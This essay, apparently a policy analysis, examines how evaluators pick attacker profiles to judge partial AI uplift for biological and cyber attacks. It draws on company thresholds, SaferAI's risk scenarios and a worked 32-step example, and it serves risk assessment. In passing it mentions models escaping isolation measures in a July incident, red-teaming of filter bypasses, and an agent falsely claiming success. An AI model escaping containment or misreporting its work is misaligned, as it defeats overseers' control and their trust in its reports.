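When a model helps with only part of an attack, an evaluator has to decide which attackers might be able to complete it with that help. AI companies have already made part of this decision, because some thresholds in their safety frameworks specify a kind of attacker. The choice can determine whether a test result leads to stricter safeguards or no action.

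### The attackers in company thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

| Threshold | Assumed attacker | Outcome | Can partial help count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | The novice can create a known threat | Yes, if the novice can do the rest |
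| Biology and chemistry, Critical | An expert, or nobody | The expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model completes the whole process of making a threat without human help | Yes for the expert, no for the model working alone |
| Hacking, High | None named | The model removes something that limits the scale of attacks | Yes, if it removes a bottleneck |
| Hacking, Critical | None named | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Yes for finding and exploiting flaws, no for the alternative |

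OpenAI's "novice" would be an intermediate actor on the scale used here. Many of the participants in Active Site's laboratory trial fit this profile. A test on people with no scientific background would be weaker evidence of whether a model had reached the High level.

OpenAI compares a novice's chance of success with the chance the same person would have had using the tools of 2021. Suppose a novice had a 1% chance of success in 2021, 4% with last year's AI and 5% with a new model. The new model adds one point over last year's AI but four points over the 2021 tools. Using a fixed baseline keeps a series of small improvements from being dismissed one at a time as too small to matter.

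OpenAI's biology thresholds cover novices who make known threats and experts who make new ones, but not experts who make known ones. Many experts would fail to make a known threat without help. In Righetti's hypothetical, an AI coach doubles the share of biology PhDs who could make a virus. A model that helped experts this much but didn't help novices would cross neither threshold. OpenAI could reply that there are few such experts and that the High level concerns how often attacks happen.

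OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* deals with experts more directly. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, although OpenAI (2026) still describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach. The new document has three risk tiers for biology, and the lowest includes models that give experts minor uplift or lower barriers for them. Examples in that tier include step-by-step guidance with specific parameters, and general information that is useful only after an expert interprets it. These examples are very close to the kind of partial output that worries Kim.

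For hacking, the lowest tier can include material help with a live attack that uses known methods. The middle tier requires substantial uplift to "small organizations", which describes the attacker's size but not their skill. Five beginners and five professional hackers would both qualify, although they would need very different amounts of further help to finish the same incomplete attack.

The two documents also set different thresholds for severe harm. In the older one, severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer one includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. A lower threshold can bring weaker attackers into the threat model, because they may be able to cause the smaller disaster but not the larger one.

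Companies must also decide what to do when a test neither shows nor excludes a dangerous capability. OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because the company cannot rule it out. It applied this reasoning to Astra on 7 August in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and confirmed the Critical level on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI based that decision on the model's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws, so a model can reach Critical, the company's highest level for hacking, without completing an attack from start to finish.

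This rule is much stricter if the threat model assumes an expert attacker, because it is hard to rule out that an expert could finish a half-completed attack. It is often easier to rule this out for a novice.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised changes to the company's thresholds document in August, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described new safety reviews in November. Both followed a July incident in which isolation measures failed to contain the company's models, so they focus much more on what a model might do by itself than on which attackers it might help. Anthropic is considering changes to its own policy to preserve human control of AI development, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*.

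A company may also need one attacker profile for its capability tests and another for its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the company's biological weapons filters. Anthropic wants to stay ahead of even state-sponsored teams that work full-time on bypassing its safeguards. Someone skilled at bypassing filters may know little biology, and a virologist may be unable to bypass them. A threat model that assumes equal skill in biology and in bypassing filters could miss either person, or a group that includes both.

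Other companies' thresholds can be hard to apply to a partial result. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition, so two evaluators could agree on who the attacker is and how far the attacker would get, but still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold.

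### Four ways to choose the attacker

The simplest approach is to plan for the least skilled attacker. If a novice can finish an attack with AI, almost anyone can, so a warning based on novices is hard to dismiss. But that warning may come late, since experts in the ten-step model gained noticeably from AI long before novices did. A company could get an earlier warning by measuring relative uplift, but it would risk a false alarm, because a novice's chance of success can triple and still be tiny.

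Assuming the most capable attacker can mislead an evaluator, even though that attacker can do the most damage. A leading intelligence agency could probably complete an attack with almost any AI, including a useless one, so testing whether it could succeed produces constant false alarms. If the evaluator instead measures how much the AI adds, the agency may gain almost nothing, and a model that greatly helps a criminal gang would appear safe.

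A threat model can instead assume the attacker who is closest to success without AI but still usually fails, because partial help is most likely to change the outcome for this person. The table shows the results of the ten-step model when the AI covers five steps and people with different levels of skill do the other five.

| User's own chance on each step | Chance of finishing without AI | Chance of finishing with AI | Absolute uplift (points) |
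|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.0006% | 0.19% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.4% | 2.3 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 13% | 10.2 |
| 83% | 15.5% | 30.5% | 15.0 |
| 90% | 35% | 46% | 10.8 |
| 99% | 90% | 90% | 0 |

The person who gains most succeeds at 83% of steps, which is between the novice and the expert in the earlier examples. People who succeed at 99% of steps gain nothing from an AI that is right 95% of the time, because they do better by ignoring it.

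The person who gains most also changes as the AI improves. When it covers nine of the ten steps, the largest uplift goes to someone who has a 74% chance of completing each step and would finish all ten alone about 5% of the time. When it covers all ten, the least skilled person gains most. An evaluator would therefore have to choose the attacker profile again when a model improves.

This profile is difficult to use in practice. There is little data on how often different kinds of people fail at each step of an attack. An evaluator could also tailor the attacker to the AI by assuming someone who can do everything except the steps it covers. Any AI would help such an attacker, but there may be no one like that. The profile may also neglect a larger group whose members each gain less but together add more successful attacks.

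Assessing several attackers makes it harder to overlook a group, but it takes more work and gives more chances for error. If an evaluator tests nine attacker profiles and each has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%. A company that wants to release a model could also emphasise whichever profile shows the least danger. It can avoid both problems by deciding before the tests what action each result would lead to for each attacker.

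When progress is partial, there is a strong case for assuming several attacker profiles, because each profile used alone produces different errors. A useful minimum would be two profiles, one of someone who already has most of the necessary skills and one of a less skilled person from a much larger group. OpenAI's biology thresholds already use two attackers but pair each with a different outcome. Adding a case in which an expert or near-expert makes a known threat would fill the gap between them.

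### SaferAI's nine scenarios

Murray and colleagues built the fullest example of the side-by-side approach in a project led by the research organisation SaferAI. They combined different attackers, targets and methods, then removed combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as amateurs attacking critical infrastructure. The table lists the nine remaining combinations, with the estimated effect of the AI available in October 2025 on total risk.

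| Attacker | Target | Attack | Effect on total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and fraudulent business emails | Largest rise |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Data theft using bought passwords | Rise |
| OC2 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Phishing and password-stealing software | Rise |
| OC3 | Organisations with money or valuable data | Flooding a service with traffic | Rise |
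| OC3 | Small companies | Ransomware | Rise |
| OC3 | Large companies | Ransomware | Fall |
| OC4 | Small infrastructure facilities | Sabotage | Rise |
| OC4 | Large infrastructure facilities | Sabotage | Rise |
| OC5 | Targets of interest to states | Espionage | Fall |

The researchers kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. The increase in risk in seven of the nine scenarios therefore does not show that AI would increase the risk from seven-ninths of all cyberattacks.

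For each scenario, they estimated the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage each success causes. Multiplying the four gives the expected damage per year. They made one set of estimates for attackers without useful AI, another for attackers with the best AI of the time, and a third for attackers with an AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks. One benchmark, Cybench, consists of competition puzzles, and the other, BountyBench, uses real software flaws.

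This approach can count partial help that a pass-fail test of one attacker would miss. An AI that never finishes an attack could still raise the chance of success at one step, attract more attackers or let them choose richer targets. Because the four factors multiply, expected damage would roughly double if AI raised each by 20%.

OC1 phishing had the largest estimated increase in risk, because AI could write personalised emails and gather information about their recipients. In OC5 espionage, by contrast, the estimates for all four factors fell. The stated reason was that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers and might mislead them. A 10% fall in each factor would reduce total risk by about 34%.

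A state agency could stop using a tool that made its attacks worse, so a large fall is hard to believe. Murray and colleagues think part of the fall came from how the estimators expressed uncertainty. For quantities such as damage, the models calculate the average as (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest value, m the most likely and b the highest. Suppose that without AI the lowest value is $1 million, the most likely $10 million and the highest $200 million. The average is about $40 million. If the estimate with AI keeps the same most likely value but narrows the range to between $5 million and $20 million, the average drops to about $11 million, and expected damage appears to fall by almost three-quarters.

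The two ransomware scenarios are a better comparison, because both involve OC3 attackers using the same general method. With better AI, the estimated number of attackers and successful attacks rose considerably for small companies, but only a little for large ones. If these estimates are right, a threat model needs to specify the target as well as the attacker, because the same partial help can be valuable against one target and nearly useless against another. The FortiGate campaign, in which the attacker abandoned well-defended victims for weaker ones, also suggests this.

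The nine scenarios show no consistent pattern by attacker level, which is reasonable evidence against assuming the same attacker for every kind of attack. But they can't show how skill changes the value of a given partial output, because the target and method change along with the attacker. Amateurs appear only in phishing and OC5 attackers only in espionage, so no two scenarios compare different skill levels on the same attack.

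Most of the estimates also came from an AI. Nine of the 43 human specialists the researchers approached made estimates for ransomware attacks on small companies. They worked in two rounds, with a discussion in between. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played five invented experts, and one human specialist checked the results for implausible values.

On the one scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human figures on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. An error of that size could easily hide a real difference between low-level and high-level attackers, or suggest a difference that doesn't exist.

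The humans were not fully reliable either. One person's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because they ignored the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. They publish the numbers so that experts can find which estimate they disagree on. This is useful in arguments about partial help, because two people who disagree about the risk from amateur phishers might find that they agree on the chance of success and differ only on how many people would try.

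### Who uses the help, and who could not have attacked before

A list of attacker profiles can still mix up two effects. An AI tool may help a capable group do more harm, or it may allow new people to attack. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) assesses these effects separately. Its "threat actor profile" covers the abilities and aims of the tool's likely users, and its "broadened attacker base" covers whether less skilled people can now do what once required expertise.

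They apply this to attackers who ask a chatbot for help with individual tasks, such as fixing a piece of code. They wrote 100 technical requests that revealed no harmful purpose and put each one to three models five times.

| Model | Share of requests it did not refuse | Share it answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

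Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk to be moderate, though these scores alone might alarm an evaluator because the models would help with almost any request and were often right. Many kinds of attacker would find the help useful, including state-backed groups, but it mostly sped up techniques they already knew. Using it also took technical knowledge, so it did not enable many new attackers.

They made that judgement about chatbots from 2024 and warned that automation could change it. In RAND's later test, agents solved every challenge with almost no guidance, which suggests that it has changed for some tasks. The two questions are still useful for judging an agent that stops partway, because a skilled group may gain a great deal from the finished part even if no new attackers can use it.

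Lukošiūtė and Swanda's other example, phishing, seems to contradict the SaferAI estimates, even though Swanda contributed to both papers. They point out that the FBI saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another organisation recorded a sharp drop in March 2023 and attributed it to the closure of a service that gave away internet addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing more than fluent AI writing increased it, writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing.

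Email fluency may even be the wrong thing to measure. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite researcher Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write obviously suspicious messages so that only the most gullible people reply.

The two papers can be partly reconciled because the SaferAI estimates assume better AI, which can research its victims as well as write to them. But neither SaferAI benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, so the benchmark scores provide little evidence about the scenario with the largest estimated increase.

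### A worked example with 24 of 32 steps

A partial result is easier to interpret when the attack stays the same and only the attacker changes. Suppose an agent reliably completes 24 steps of a 32-step attack. Of the remaining eight steps, six need only instructions that anyone can find online, and two require specialist debugging. The next table gives invented chances of success for three people who take over from the agent.

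| User | Each step with public instructions | Each debugging step | All eight steps | Whole attack without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 80% | 2% | 0.01% | 0.00001% |
| Intermediate actor | 95% | 30% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Expert | 99% | 80% | 60% | 42% |

The last column assumes that, working alone, the novice would complete the agent's 24 steps in 0.1% of attempts, the intermediate actor in 10% and the expert in 70%.

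The novice's chance of success rises a thousandfold but is still about 1 in 10,000. The six steps with public instructions are only a modest obstacle, since the novice would get through all of them about 26% of the time. Debugging is the bottleneck, and the agent has done nothing to remove it.

The intermediate actor's chance of success rises tenfold, to about 1 in 15. Someone who would almost certainly have failed now has a realistic chance, particularly with several attempts. A threat model that includes only novices and experts would leave this actor out.

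The expert's chance of success rises by 18 percentage points, from 42% to 60%. This is the largest gain of the three, but the expert would often have succeeded anyway. The time saved may matter more. If all the steps took equally long, the expert would have only a quarter of the work left and could attack up to four times as many targets. At the higher success rate, that would mean almost six times as many successful attacks. Time spent checking the agent's work would reduce the gain.

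Whether this agent reaches OpenAI's High level for hacking therefore depends on which attacker we assume, which the threshold doesn't specify. A model meets the threshold if it removes something that limits the scale of attacks. The agent plainly does this for an expert who is short of time, but not for a novice who can't debug.

A higher score would not necessarily mean more danger. Suppose one new model can also do the two debugging steps, which raises its score to 26. Another can do the six steps with public instructions but not the debugging, so it scores 30.

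| User | Agent completes 24 steps | Agent completes 26, including debugging | Agent completes 30, without debugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.01% | 26% | 0.04% |
| Intermediate actor | 6.6% | 74% | 9% |
| Expert | 60% | 94% | 64% |

The lower-scoring model is much more dangerous whichever of the three people uses it. The novice is about 650 times as likely to finish with it as with the model that scores 30.

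The two debugging steps may also not be independent. If both come from the same fault, a person who solves one has solved the other. With the original agent, the novice's chance would then rise from 0.01% to 0.5%, and the intermediate actor's from 6.6% to 22%. Murray and colleagues allow for such links by asking experts for one combined probability when an attacker has to use the same tactic several times.

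An evaluator who reported only "24 out of 32" would leave out almost all of this. A more useful report would identify the two debugging steps as the main obstacle and explain whether the agent always stops there or gets past them with more attempts or a larger budget. It would estimate each attacker's chance of finishing with and without the AI, and how much time the AI saves. It would also give the evidence for those estimates, since a trial with intermediate actors is much stronger evidence than a guess about what they can debug.

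The report should also cover what an attacker could do with an unfinished run. An attacker who has completed 24 steps may already have stolen files, and may be able to sell the access to someone who can do the rest. The evaluator needs to check whether the agent leaves an accurate record of its work, because a novice who receives a false claim of success may not know anything is left to do. Finally, the report should state what would make its result out of date, which in this example is the release of any model that can do the debugging.
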